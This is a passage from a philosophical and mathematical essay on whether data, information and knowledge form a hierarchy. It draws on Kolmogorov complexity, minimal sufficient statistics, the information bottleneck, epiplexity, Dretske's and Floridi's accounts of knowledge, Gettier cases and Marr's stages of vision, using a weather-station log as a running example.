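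Unlike Shannon's measure, Kolmogorov complexity is defined for a single string. In Weaver's example, choosing between the King James Bible and the word "Yes" involves one bit, but the shortest program that prints the Bible is presumably millions of bits long.

A string can have high complexity without holding much worth knowing. If someone tosses a fair coin 1,000 times and writes down the results, almost certainly no program much shorter than the record can print it. By Kolmogorov's measure, practically every bit of that record is information, even though all of it is noise.

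### A thousand days of rain

To separate pattern from noise, mathematicians describe a string in two parts. The first is a model that captures the string's regularities, and the second gives the details the model leaves open.

Suppose a weather station in a rainy town writes 1 for each day with rain and 0 for each dry day, and after 1,000 days the log holds 700 ones. Copying it out takes 1,000 bits. A shorter description starts with the model "1,000 entries, 700 of them ones". If the receiver already knows the length, the count is one of 1,001 possible numbers and costs about 10 bits. (Stating the length would cost roughly another 10.) The details then have to pick out the actual log from all the logs with 700 ones. There are about 2⁸⁷⁶ of these, so the choice costs about 876 bits:

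log₂ 1001 + log₂ C(1000, 700) ≈ 10 + 876 = 886 bits

C(1000, 700) is the number of ways to choose 700 days out of 1,000. The table compares this model with three others, for a log whose rainy days are split equally between odd and even dates and follow no other pattern.

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the details | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 1,000 entries | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 700 ones | 10 | 876 | 886 |
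| 350 ones on odd days, 350 on even days | 18 | 872 | 890 |
| Exactly this log | 886 | 0 | 886 |

"Any 1,000 entries" is too loose because it leaves out that rain is common. Counting odd and even days separately adds 8 bits and saves only 4. "Exactly this log" has the same total as "700 ones", but it includes all the random variation in the weather in the model.

The theory therefore requires a model to be both sufficient and minimal. A model is sufficient if the two-part description is as short as the shortest program for the string, give or take a small constant. The sufficient model that takes the fewest bits to state is the minimal sufficient statistic, which for this log is the count of 700. *Algorithmic Statistics* gives a similar example from classical statistics. The average of a sample can be a minimal sufficient statistic, while the separate averages of its odd and even members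 are sufficient but include irrelevant information.

The count is not the best model for every log with 700 ones. If all the rain came first, the model "700 ones, then 300 zeros" leaves no details to specify. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) shows that at most about one in a thousand of the logs with 700 ones has a description ten or more bits shorter than the 876. Real weather logs are among the exceptions because rainy days tend to come in runs, so a good model of one would include the chance that one wet day follows another.

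### What Vitányi calls meaningful

In *Meaningful Information*, the computer scientist Vitányi applies the split to a series of planetary observations. The model, which he calls meaningful information, consists of the laws of gravity and the settings of the observations. The details, which he calls accidental information, are the measurement errors. When the models are programs of a suitable kind, the length of the minimal sufficient statistic is the string's "sophistication".

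A record of 1,000 fair coin tosses has high complexity but a sophistication of about zero, because "any 1,000 entries" is already the best model. Vitányi also proves that in some strings almost all the information is meaningful, so the simplest explanation of the string is the string itself. Coin tosses and other simple random processes almost never produce such strings. Kolmogorov questioned whether they occur in nature, and Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, treat that as a philosophical question.

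"Meaningful" here means regular, which isn't how most people use the word. If somebody asks whether it rained on 14 July, the answer lies in the 876 bits of accidental information. If 1,000 tosses of a bent coin happened to produce the same string, it would split into meaningful and accidental information the same way, although one record is about rain and the other is about a coin. The minimal sufficient statistic depends only on the string, so it differs from Floridi's semantic information, which is always about something.

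Pieter Adriaans, who would drop the concept of semantic information altogether, accepts that the regular part leaves out most of what people care about. He imagines an all-knowing demon that writes a compressed book about the universe. Part one gives the laws of nature, and part two gives every fact that the laws leave open. One of his earliest memories, of sitting behind his mother on her bicycle in the Dutch town of Middelburg around 1958, would belong in part two, and he thinks such facts make our lives meaningful.

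### No program can find the best split

Nobody can write a program that calculates the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If somebody had one, they could add a few lines that search for the first string with a complexity above some number much larger than the program's length, say a billion bits, and print it. But the extended program would still be far shorter than a billion bits, so the string it printed would have a complexity below a billion bits, which is a contradiction. Vitányi uses a similar argument to show that no program can calculate sophistication either.

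K(x) also depends on which computer runs the programs. Changing the computer changes K(x) by no more than a fixed amount, which hardly matters for very long strings, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Information* concludes that the measure reveals little about small data sets. The figures of 10 and 876 bits come from a simpler calculation, which considers only models that count ones. Statisticians who want usable results do much the same. Under the minimum description length principle, developed mostly by Jorma Rissanen, they choose a family of models in advance and then pick the member that gives the shortest two-part description.

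The choice of family affects what counts as noise. If a log alternates strictly between 0 and 1 for 1,000 days, the counting family captures only the total of 500 ones and leaves about 995 bits as noise. A family that includes repeating patterns captures the pattern "01" and leaves only the number of repetitions.

A family of models can also be too broad. If it includes a universal program, one that can run every other program, an analyst can call that program the model and count everything else, even the laws of gravity, as detail. Every string then has zero sophistication. Vitányi avoids this by admitting only programs that finish on every input. He shows that three different classes of models then agree on the amount of meaningful information, apart from a term that grows very slowly with the length of the string. The ideal split is therefore less arbitrary than the choice of family suggests,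 but analysts of real data must use families they can compute.

### The information bottleneck

Vitányi looks for a pattern within a single string. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, instead define the relevant part of a signal as the information it provides about something else. For example, a transcript of recorded speech takes up far less space than the sound and preserves the words, but it loses most of what is relevant to identifying the speaker by voice.

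Let X be the signal, Y the thing that somebody wants to know about, and X̃ a compressed version of X. The method looks for the X̃ that minimises

L = I(X̃;X) − β I(X̃;Y)

where I is mutual information, as in Shannon's theory. The first term is how much of the signal the summary keeps, and the second is how much the summary reveals about Y. The number β sets the exchange rate, meaning how many bits of the signal are worth keeping for each bit about Y. If β is zero, the best summary is a single symbol that stands for everything. As β grows, the summaries become more detailed.

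Suppose a station notes each day whether it was wet or dry and whether it was warm or cold, and all four combinations are equally likely. Each day's entry holds 2 bits. An umbrella seller wants to know only about rain. For her, keeping nothing gives L = 0, keeping only the rain column gives 1 − β, and keeping both columns gives 2 − β. If β is 3, these come to 0, −2 and −1, so she should keep only the rain column, which gives the lowest L. If β is 0.5, she should keep nothing. A heating engineer who wants to know only about temperature, also using β = 3, would keep the temperature column and discard the rain column.

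Tishby and colleagues say that no single trade-off is right. This makes their method more widely useful than the search for minimal sufficient statistics. The 2023 review *To Compress or Not to Compress* explains that the bottleneck method was developed because most probability distributions have no exact minimal sufficient statistic.

This measure comes closest of the formal ones to Ackoff's idea that information answers a question, because Y serves as the question. But the user has to choose Y, since nothing in X determines that choice. The user also has to know how X and Y are related, for instance from a collection of recordings that people have already transcribed. A summary therefore depends on both the data and someone's earlier knowledge, as a voltmeter reading does.

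### Patterns that a limited computer can find

Both methods describe what an ideal reader could extract, but a real reader may extract far less, for example from an encrypted report. The same is true of the output of a pseudorandom generator, a program that imitates chance by stretching a short secret number into a long string. The string has low complexity, but in practice it looks like noise to anyone without the number.

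Finzi and colleagues, whose experiments with cellular automata showed that equal amounts of processing can leave very different amounts to learn, build the reader's limits into the split. Among all programs P that run within a time limit T, they choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to specify the details the program leaves open. They call the length of the selected program "epiplexity", short for epistemic complexity, and the second term "time-bounded entropy". They prove that the output of a secure pseudorandom generator has almost no epiplexity and nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy, as it should for a reader who can't tell it from random bits.

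Since nobody can search through all programs, they train neural networks and estimate how much each network absorbed from its data. The rain log shows the principle of their simpler method. A learner could forecast each day's chance of rain as (rainy days so far + 1) / (days so far + 2). Her penalties, counted in bits as for usable information, would add up to 886 over the 1,000 days, whatever the order of the wet and dry days. If she had used her final forecast of just under 70 percent from the start, they would have added up to 881. The difference of about 5 bits is an estimate of what she learned. It is lower than the 10 bits for the count because a rough rate is enough for good forecasts.

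Finzi and colleagues do the same subtraction with the training records of language models. They concede that their method isn't rigorous. A stricter, slower method usually gives figures several times lower, though the two tend to rank data sets in a similar order.

They compared web text, records of chess games and small images, using networks with up to 160 million parameters. The images held the most total information but the least epiplexity. Over 99 percent of their information was random, such as the exact colours of pixels. Text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess, but in every case epiplexity was a tiny share of the total information. In a separate estimate for much larger data sets, epiplexity rose considerably when the images were in a compressed code, probably because the code let the network focus on larger features.

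In the chess experiment, one group of networks was trained on the moves of each game followed by the final position, and another on the final position followed by the moves. For an ideal reader, the order doesn't change the total information. With enough computing power, the position-first networks predicted the games less well but absorbed more structure. After further training on new tasks, both groups did equally well on chess puzzles, but the position-first networks were clearly better at judging which side was ahead. This supports a modest version of the rank claim, since the pattern was useful beyond the original data. Finzi and colleagues warn that a network can also absorb a lot of structure that is irrelevant to a given task.

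A network may learn something that doesn't resemble the process that produced its data. Finzi and colleagues generated sequences of eight symbols from a table that gives, for each symbol, the probabilities of the next one. They showed the networks only some of the table's rows. Generating a sequence only requires looking up the table, but the networks also had to estimate the missing rows from the sequence itself, which they learned to do. Epiplexity was higher when the networks saw part of the table than when they saw all or none of it. Finzi and colleagues quote the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, who says that a reader who can predict the murderer's name in a detective story must have worked out who did it. The author doesn't have to work this out, and may simply have picked the murderer before starting to write.

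Later work treats epiplexity as relative to the learner. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) adds a limit on the learner's size and concludes that a model training on its own output needs data that are neither too simple nor too hard for it. Measuring epiplexity still takes a lot of compute, and *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither existing method gives a low-compute signal that could guide training from one batch to the next.

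### Adriaans against the epistemologists

Adriaans thinks formal theories of this kind compete with classical epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge. Epistemologists ask whether a belief is true and justified. He would ask which model best fits the observations so far. By Bayes' rule, the most probable model M for data D is the one for which P(M) × P(D|M) is highest, and this is also the model that minimises

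−log₂ P(M) − log₂ P(D|M)

The most probable model is the one with the shortest two-part description, counting the bits for the model plus the bits for the remaining details of the data.

Adriaans borrows an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which a man called Henry drives through a county full of fake barns, not knowing that they are only façades. When Henry sees something that looks like a barn, his best model, given a lifetime of seeing barns, is that it is one. If he gets out and finds a façade, he will switch to another model, perhaps that he is on a film set. Adriaans argues that the theory justifies Henry both times, and that saying "I know" would add nothing. Because scientific theories are always open to revision, Adriaans sees no loss in giving up certainty.

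This is a good account of how to change one's mind, but it doesn't replace truth, because a good model of a string is not yet a belief about the world. Suppose the rain sensor sticks, so that the log shows rain on all 1,000 days. "Print 1,000 ones" is a very good model of this log, but it would be false to say that it rained every day. The model leads to a belief about rain only if somebody assumes that the log follows the weather. *Algorithmic information theory* similarly describes the models in the minimum description length approach as ways of expressing useful properties of data, not as hidden processes that generated the data or as anybody's degrees of belief.

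Adriaans can reply that the data should include more than the log. If we add the neighbouring station's readings, the best description of all the data will probably include the fact that the sensor is stuck. But those readings are a second source, like a good thermometer next to the overheated sensor, and they can also mislead if both stations share a fault.

Henry's case has the same gap. His evidence and his best model are the same whether he is looking at a façade or at the county's one real barn, but a farmer who wants to store hay there needs to know which it is. Henry also can't be sure that his model is the best one, only that it is the best he has thought of, because no program can find the shortest description in every case.

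### Two parts and three levels

Adriaans once asked his colleagues about the division into data, information and knowledge, and reports that almost none of them found it clear or valuable. The mathematics yields only two parts. A defender of the hierarchy could treat the log as data, but both of Ackoff's upper levels, information and knowledge, would fall in the model. Ackoff would call the count of 700 rainy days information, because it answers a "how many" question, and the laws of gravity knowledge, because they describe how a system works. By Vitányi's measure, the two differ only in length.

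The data contain the pattern, which reverses the order of inclusion in the pyramid. Vitányi shows that the data determine their sufficient models, apart from a few extra bits, while the model "700 ones" fits about 2⁸⁷⁶ different logs and so does not determine the data.

A pattern depends on data, since there is no pattern without a record that has it. But which comes first varies with the person. The analyst works from the log to the count, while anyone who receives her two-part description starts with the count and uses it to rebuild the log.

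The mathematics separates what is regular in a record from what is accidental, and the separation is exact once somebody has chosen the models to consider. It doesn't formalize the hierarchy of data, information and knowledge, or rank the two parts by their value to a reader. A town planner sizing a storm drain needs the pattern, while an insurer checking a claim for flood damage on 14 July needs an accidental detail from that day.

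## What does information need in order to become knowledge?

Information must be true to become knowledge, but truth is not enough, because the caretaker would not know the July average just by guessing it correctly. Philosophers disagree about what else is needed. Some look to the cause of the belief, and others to a justification or an explanation.

### Signals that leave no doubt

Fred Dretske wanted to explain knowledge by information, without relying on reasons or evidence. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, summarised a theory he had published as a book two years earlier. It borrows Shannon's idea that a signal tells us about a source by depending on it. But Shannon's quantities are averages over many signals, and nobody can average the news that a grandmother had a stroke with the news that a daughter is getting married. Dretske therefore defined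 what a single signal carries:

A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if the probability that s is F is 1 given r and k, but less than 1 given k alone, where k is what the receiver already knows about the source.

Here s is the thing the signal is about, F is a property it may have, and k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. With the rain sensor that is wrong one day in ten, the probability of rain after an entry of "rain" is 0.9, so the entry does not carry the information that it rained, even on the days when it did.

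When the overheated thermometer shows 27, the probability that the air was at 23 degrees is 1. By Dretske's definition, the entry "27" therefore carries the information that the air was at 23, although the caretaker can't extract it because she doesn't know about the fault. The information a signal carries depends on what produced it, not on its conventional meaning.

The dependence must also be lawful. If a town beyond the mountains happened to reach 30 degrees on 14 July as well, the station's "30" would still carry information only about the air at the station, because the reading depends on that air and would have been the same if the other town had been cooler.

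Dretske defines knowledge as belief that such information causes or sustains, and he limits the definition to what people learn by perceiving. The belief must be caused by the feature of the signal that carries the information. Suppose a friend has agreed to give three quick knocks, a pause and three more. A host who recognises the pattern knows that the friend has arrived, but one who would have believed it after any knock doesn't know, even if the friend is at the door. Since the definition doesn't require the knower to have reasons for the belief, a frog or a dog can have knowledge too. *Skepticism, Information, Closure* (Jaeger, 2004) counts this among the most influential externalist theories, which let knowledge depend on facts that the knower may be unaware of.

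This account supports two of the hierarchy's claims, dependence and sequence. Perceptual knowledge requires information, and the information comes first because it causes the belief. Dretske thought that information existed before minds did and that minds developed out of it.

### Prior knowledge inside the definition

What the receiver already knows, Dretske's k, complicates this order. In the two-digit rain log, a published second digit can carry the information that it rained only for the caretaker, who has the list of first digits. Dretske's example is a chess player who hears that her opponent's knight is not on a certain square. If she already knows that the opponent's other pieces block every other square but one, she also learns where the knight is.

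Dretske therefore explains knowledge by information, and information partly by knowledge. This looks like the circle in Moukdad's definitions. Dretske replied that k, the receiver's prior knowledge, can be removed by applying the definition repeatedly. The caretaker knows the first digits because an earlier signal informed her of them, perhaps with the help of something she already knew, and so on back to a signal that requires no prior knowledge. Scarantino notes in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* that nobody seems to have worked this out in detail.

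The chess example shows that it could work in principle, since the message carries the information that the knight is not on that square even for a listener who knows nothing about the other pieces. But she has to understand the message before it can cause the right belief. Understanding it takes concepts, which Dretske thought people acquire by learning to pick out one piece of information from everything their senses deliver.

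Dretske's 1981 book also contains a definition of information that doesn't use k. As Scarantino reports it, a signal carries the information that s is F only if a law of nature or logic guarantees that s is F whenever the signal occurs. This definition avoids the circle, but under it the published second digit carries no information about rain for anyone, including the caretaker.

### Why insist on probability 1?

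A threshold of, say, 0.9 would seem more practical. Dretske gives three reasons against it, which the weather station can illustrate.

- A report could make rain 0.91 probable and wind 0.91 probable. It would then carry both pieces of information, but perhaps not the information that the day was rainy and windy, because the probability of both could be as low as 0.82.
- Copying could lose information that no single copyist lost. Each entry from the rain sensor would carry information about the weather, and each word the clerk typed, with one error in ten, would carry information about the entry. Yet the typed word matches the weather only 82 percent of the time, which is below the threshold.
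- If a bag holds 94 red balls and 6 white ones, somebody who draws a ball without looking can't know that it is red. Dretske sees no reason to say that she has the information that it is red.

*Probability and information*, by Suppes, accepts the awkward results about joint claims and copies. People do trust a conclusion less when it rests on more premises, and they expect copies of copies to get worse, a decay that the data processing inequality describes. In response to the bag example, Suppes separates information from knowledge. If a lawyer on holiday has left his travel plans at the office, the staff have information about where he is but don't know where he is.

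Suppes's main objection was that real measurements almost never meet the condition. A Geiger counter misses some particles and registers others that weren't there. Scientists have been developing a theory of measurement error since the eighteenth century, and they now routinely publish a standard error with each result. Dretske had written that a boiler attendant who checks the gauge knows the pressure in the boiler. Suppes thought the attendant could know at most the reading, and he doubted even that.

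Dretske argued in his defence that every calculation of information holds some conditions fixed. People call a refrigerator empty even though it is full of air, because they aren't counting molecules. Engineers likewise assume that a gauge's spring won't suddenly weaken, because no signal would carry any information if every conceivable fault counted as a possibility. He admitted that the choice of what to hold fixed is partly pragmatic.

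This defence works for the spring, but not for the rain sensor, which is wrong one day in ten. Scarantino makes the same point about doorbells, because children sometimes ring and run away. He proposes that a signal carries information about something whenever it changes the probability of that thing, relative to background data. In a desert where it rains one day in a hundred, an entry of "rain" from the faulty sensor raises the probability of rain from 1 percent to about 8 percent. The entry therefore carries information about rain, even though the day was probably dry.

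Scarantino accepts that information of this kind is no longer enough to produce knowledge. A theory can define information strictly, in which case few ordinary signals carry it, or loosely, in which case knowledge needs something more than information.

### A justified belief that is true by luck

The traditional answer is that information needs justification to become knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) calls the idea that philosophers long accepted knowledge as justified true belief "a convenient fiction", because the definition's twentieth-century critics were the first to state it explicitly.

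The most famous attack on the view that knowledge is justified true belief is *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963). It assumes that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that justification carries over to whatever she deduces from a justified belief. In one of its examples, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His conclusion is a justified true belief, but it isn't knowledge.

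The caretaker is in the same situation if she has every reason to trust her sensor, but her average of 27 is right only because the errors in two false readings cancel out. Her belief is then justified and true.

One might require that knowledge not be inferred from a falsehood. That deals with Smith and the caretaker, but not with a man in a park who sees a robot dog and believes that there is a dog in the field. His belief is true, because a real dog is hidden nearby, and he did not infer it from anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also quotes an example that the Indian philosopher Dharmottara gave around 770, in which thirsty travellers see a mirage, walk towards it and find water under a rock at that spot.

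Dretske can explain all these cases in the same way. A person can be justified in believing a falsehood, but no signal can inform her of one. The president's assurance left open the possibility that somebody without ten coins would get the job, so Smith never had the information. Henry, who doesn't suspect that he is driving past fake barns, also lacks the information he needs, even when he looks at the one real barn. The Informational Turn's *Dretske’s Account of Knowledge Against Some Epistemological Cases* calculates that with nine façades and one real barn, the probability that what he sees is a real barn is only one in ten. If Henry already knew which nine were fake, he would know that the tenth was real.

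The result depends on which barns one counts. If the nearest façade stood on a film set a thousand miles away, Dretske would presumably ignore it, and Henry would know that he was looking at a barn. Dretske's definition does not specify how near a fake has to be to matter.

### Information that somebody can account for

Floridi thinks that luck is only a symptom. *Semantic information and the network theory of account* (Floridi, 2010) describes an oracle that answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a magic coin that is always right. A scribe writes down the answers, such as "Berlin is in Germany" and "Berlin is not the largest city in Europe". The scribe is rational to trust this method, but Floridi says the scribe has only information, not knowledge, because each entry depends on its own coin toss and none helps to explain any other.

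On this view, information also needs an answer to the question "how come?" to become knowledge. If the water in Mary's kettle is boiling, the answer may be that she wants tea, that she filled the kettle and switched it on, or that current is heating the element and the steam has not yet tripped the switch. Floridi models an account as a network of pipes. The fact to be explained raises questions, say ten yes-or-no questions, and the answers flow to it from a source through documents, witnesses or experiments. The narrowest part of the network limits how many answers can arrive. If all the answers arrive and are correct, the source accounts for the fact.

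A person then knows something if four conditions hold:

- It is semantic information, and therefore true.
- There is a correct account of it.
- The person is informed of it.
- The person is also informed that the account explains it.

Floridi argues that this avoids Gettier's problem because a correct account must apply to the fact it explains, whereas a good justification can support a false belief. The table compares the three definitions.

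| Case | Justified true belief | Dretske | Floridi |
|---|---|---|---|
| The caretaker guesses 27 and is right | No knowledge | No knowledge | No knowledge |
| Her average is right because two errors cancel | Knowledge | No knowledge | No knowledge |
| The scribe believes the magic coin | Knowledge | Knowledge, if the coin obeys a law | No knowledge |
| She averages a sound log but can't explain the weather | Knowledge | Knowledge | Depends on what she must explain |

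The last row is a difficulty for Floridi. If "how come the July average was 27?" is about the weather, the caretaker needs some meteorology to know the average, which is too much to ask. If it is about where the figure came from, she can answer with the readings and the arithmetic, but that is close to an ordinary justification. Floridi allows degrees of knowledge, and the minimum set of questions a person must answer depends on the setting, so he could require little of a caretaker and more of a meteorologist.

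The fourth condition may also allow luck again. Floridi holds that someone who looks at a stopped watch at a moment when it happens to be right is informed of the time, although she doesn't know it. If people can be informed by luck, they can also be informed by luck that an account is correct. The scribe could ask the oracle whether the kettle is boiling because Mary wants tea, and then ask nine more such questions. He would seem to meet all four conditions by tossing coins. Floridi could accept this, since the scribe's entries would now explain one another. He concedes that nobody can be certain that her account is the right one, but he treats this as a problem for every theory of knowledge.

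Of these theories, Floridi's fits the pyramid best. He compares truth, information and knowledge to nested Russian dolls, so whatever somebody knows is also information. He considers knowledge much rarer than information, since some facts about prehistoric peoples, for instance, may never get an account. His word "upgrade" also suggests rank, but he admits that it hardly matters whether a bus driver knows that the light is red or is merely informed of it, as long as he stops.

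### Rattlesnakes nobody has met

The examples so far concern particular things, such as a day's weather or a kettle. General claims are harder to fit into the hierarchy. *The knowledge pyramid* (Frické, 2009) considers the statement that most rattlesnakes are dangerous. Observers can record that individual snakes were dangerous, but nothing about unrecorded snakes follows deductively from those records.

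If only deduction can turn data into information, the statement isn't information, although it is just what a hiker would want to know. If induction (inference from observed cases to unobserved ones) is allowed too, true data at the base of the pyramid can yield false information above it.

When the caretaker used the average to set the thermostat for the next summer, she assumed that one July would resemble another, which arithmetic can't show. The assumption is easy to miss because the average itself does follow from the thirty-one readings by arithmetic.

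A defender can reply that data may support a general claim without entailing it. Suppose a zoologist catches ten rattlesnakes at random from a large population, and all ten are dangerous. If she began by treating every possible proportion of dangerous snakes as equally likely, the probability that most of the population is dangerous is 1 − (1/2)¹¹, or about 0.9995. In his later encyclopedia article for ISKO, Frické uses the stronger claim that all rattlesnakes are dangerous. If there are a million snakes and she starts from the same assumption, the probability of that claim after ten catches is only 11 in 1,000,001.

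Both figures depend on the starting point, which didn't come from observing the ten snakes. Background knowledge can even reverse the effect of an observation, as the statistician I. J. Good showed with an example that Scarantino recounts. Suppose we know that we live in one of two worlds, each with a million other birds. One has 100 crows, all black. The other has 1,000 black crows and one white crow. We pick a bird at random and it is a black crow, which is about ten times likelier in the second world. If the two worlds seemed equally likely before, the probability that all crows are black falls from 50 percent to about 9 percent.

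The probabilistic reply answers the first half of the dilemma, because "most rattlesnakes are dangerous" can count as information that the data support. The second half still holds, because ten dangerous snakes could come from a mostly harmless population. This is less damaging than Frické suggests, because his own view provides no certain foundation either. In the ISKO article he holds that all knowledge is conjectural, including our knowledge of data. His argument does refute the view that information is data with the irrelevant parts filtered out, because the general claim covers snakes that are not in the data.

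The zoologist's example also weakens the sequence claim. Her calculation measures how well the data support a hypothesis that somebody has already thought of, perhaps a hiker on seeing the first snake. The hypothesis still depends on data for support.

### Knowledge without justification

Frické's own solution in *The knowledge pyramid* is to give up the distinction between information and knowledge. He identifies both with what philosophers call weak knowledge, which is true belief in a person or, in the public case, a true view that a community holds. Neither kind needs justification, so the pyramid's information and knowledge levels become one.

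People sometimes use "know" to mean only that someone has a true belief. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone planning a surprise party asks whether Eugene knows about it. If Eugene believes there will be a party, the answer is yes, however he got the idea. Most philosophers who accept this sense also recognise a stronger one, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* quotes Bertrand Russell, Keith Lehrer and Marshall Swain as saying that a lucky true belief falls short of knowledge.

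Dropping justification does little harm when somebody else has already checked the truth. A teacher with an answer sheet can count how many pupils know the capital of Austria without asking for their reasons. It does more harm when nobody has checked. If one caretaker guessed that the July average was 27 and another calculated it from a sound log, both have weak knowledge of it. Only the one who used the log has a method that will work again in August and a reason to give a colleague who thinks the figure was 24. An organisation that stored both figures as "knowledge" would have no way to tell which one to rely on.

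Frické's definition also has trouble with records that nobody has read. In the ISKO article he says that all data are information, and gives an unmanned weather station's recordings as an example of data. He also describes information as the recorded counterpart of weak knowledge. But until someone reads the station's log, nobody believes its entries and no community holds a view about them. He could count a true record as information even if nobody believes it, but then he would have dropped belief as well as justification.

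Ackoff's know-how falls outside this merger, because weak knowledge consists of statements. Frické still recommends that managers think of knowledge as know-that, including rules, for example that turning down the thermostat makes a room cooler.

### What belongs to the content and what to the knower

Truth is a property of the content. Whether the July average was 27 depends on the air temperature, even if nobody ever calculates it. Belief is a relation between a person and some content, so processing the entries in a log can't add belief to the log.

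Justification depends partly on how well the evidence supports a belief and partly on why the person holds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman, Ingrid, who ignores excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous, then comes to believe it because a black cat crosses the street. Her evidence supports what she believes, and a statistician with some background knowledge could calculate how strongly without asking what she thinks. But she doesn't hold the belief because of that evidence, and that is a fact about her. Dretske's requirement that information cause the belief is also about how a person came to believe something.

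An explanation can likewise be separated from a person's understanding of it. Metals expand when heated because their atoms move more vigorously and sit further apart on average, and this explains the expansion whether or not anyone understands it. Floridi accepts that a textbook contains knowledge because it holds such explanations. He adds that knowing seems to require understanding, so his definition has two conditions about content and two about a person.

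The hierarchy's last step therefore differs from its first. A clerk can improve a file by correcting the readings, attaching the evidence for them and adding a meteorologist's explanation of the warm July. When the caretaker retires, her successor inherits the improved file, but he doesn't know the July average until he reads the file and believes the figure for the right reason.

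## Does perception run from raw input to meaning?

Before the caretaker's successor can believe anything about July, he has to look at the file, pick out marks on the page, recognise them as digits and understand what they stand for. This sounds like the hierarchy operating within one person. Cognitive science, the joint study of the mind by psychologists, linguists, philosophers and computer scientists, seems the natural field for examining this idea. Since the 1950s many of its researchers have described the mind as a system that processes signals from the senses in stages, and they can test by experiment whether the later stages really begin only after the earlier ones finish.

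### From light to shape

David Marr, a British scientist who worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the clearest account of such stages. Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision*, describes seeing as a sequence of representations that the brain computes one from another. When somebody looks at a water pail, there are four:

- The image gives the intensity of the light at each point, as the receptor cells in the eye detect it.
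- The primal sketch marks where the intensity changes and groups these places into edges, blobs and boundaries.
- The 2½-D sketch gives the slant and rough distance of each visible surface, as seen from where the viewer stands.
- The 3-D model gives the shape of the whole pail in a form that does not depend on the viewpoint.

Marr thought that nobody could get from the image to the pail's shape in one step, so each stage has to prepare for the next. In his view, every representation makes some facts easy to see and others harder. For example, the number thirty-seven is 37 in decimal and 100101 in binary. Both numerals hold the same information, but decimal makes it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten, and binary whether it is a power of two. A stage of vision can likewise be useful without adding any information about the scene. Xu and colleagues measure this kind of gain as usable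 information.

However, the image alone does not determine how far away things are. The Necker cube, a line drawing of a wire cube, fits two different cubes in space, and a viewer's perception flips between them. To get from an image to surfaces, the visual system has to rely on assumptions about the world. Marr discusses, for example, the assumption that lighting usually changes gradually across a scene, whereas the reflectance of surfaces often changes abruptly at their edges. Such assumptions play the same role as theory in reading a voltmeter. The viewer need not be aware of them, just as the caretaker need not know how her sensor works, but visual processing depends on them from an early stage.

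Marr is at least as well known for his three levels of analysis, and a diagram of these can look like another pyramid. His example is a supermarket cash register. The level of computational theory covers what the register does and why. It adds prices, because the order in which goods reach the cashier shouldn't affect the bill, and buying an item and then returning it should leave the bill unchanged. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the register adds, for instance by using decimal digits, starting from the right and carrying. The hardware level covers its gears or transistors. A child adding with a pencil may use the same algorithm on quite different hardware.

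When the register adds 3 and 4, all three descriptions are true of the same event. The hardware doesn't produce the theory of addition in a later step, so the levels have no bearing on whether perception runs in sequence from raw input to meaning. Each stage of vision can be described at all three levels. For edge detection, the three descriptions cover why a visual system should find edges, how it finds them and which cells do this.

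### Less information, more classification

Marr's sequence ends with a shape, which is not yet a belief that something is a pail or a cat. *Sensation and Perception* (Dretske, 1981) explains how experience becomes belief. It is an excerpt from the book in which Dretske defined knowledge as belief caused by information. He thought sensing and knowing differ in how they code information, and he objected to psychologists who treated them as earlier and later parts of one continuous process.

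Dretske gives the terms "analog" and "digital" an unusual meaning. A signal carries a piece of information in digital form if it carries nothing more specific about the same thing. If it also carries more specific information about that thing, it carries the piece in analog form. The information that a cat is on the chair is in digital form in the sentence "There is a cat on the chair". It is in analog form in a photograph, because a photograph cannot show a cat without also showing roughly what colour and size the cat is and how it is sitting.

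Dretske illustrates the step from analog to digital with a device for learner drivers. A speedometer registers any whole-number speed from 0 to 99 miles per hour. A converter then sounds one of four tones to show which gear the car should be in. If all hundred speeds are equally likely, the pointer carries log₂ 100, or roughly 6.6, bits of information about the speed.

| Speed (mph) | Tone | Bits the tone carries |
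|---|---|---|
| 0–14 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 15–24 | 2 | 3.3 |
| 25–49 | 3 | 2.0 |
| 50–99 | 4 | 1.0 |

On average the tone carries about 1.7 bits, roughly a quarter of the information that went in. The driver hears the same tone at 32 and at 43 miles per hour, which makes it useful for choosing a gear. For Dretske, classification consists of this loss of information, because a system that kept every difference between two cats would never put them in the same class.

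This is strong evidence against literal inclusion. The caretaker's average also discards detail, but she could have kept the readings beside it. Classifying a scene as "a cat" requires leaving out most of what the senses delivered, because otherwise the result is just another copy of the scene.

Dretske argues that the senses deliver more than people come to know. Someone glancing at a playground may see all 27 children without believing that there are 27. In experiments by the psychologist George Sperling, people saw nine or more letters for a twentieth of a second and could name only three or four. But a marker that appeared 150 milliseconds after the letters disappeared could determine which ones they named, so information about most of the letters must still have been available at that point.

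Learning to classify therefore need not involve taking in more information. A child with sharp eyes may get more information from a daffodil than her short-sighted teacher does, yet only the teacher knows that it is a daffodil. The child has to learn which parts of the information to extract. In the terms of the hierarchy, she has the data and the information but lacks the concept, and she won't get it by processing this one flower more thoroughly.

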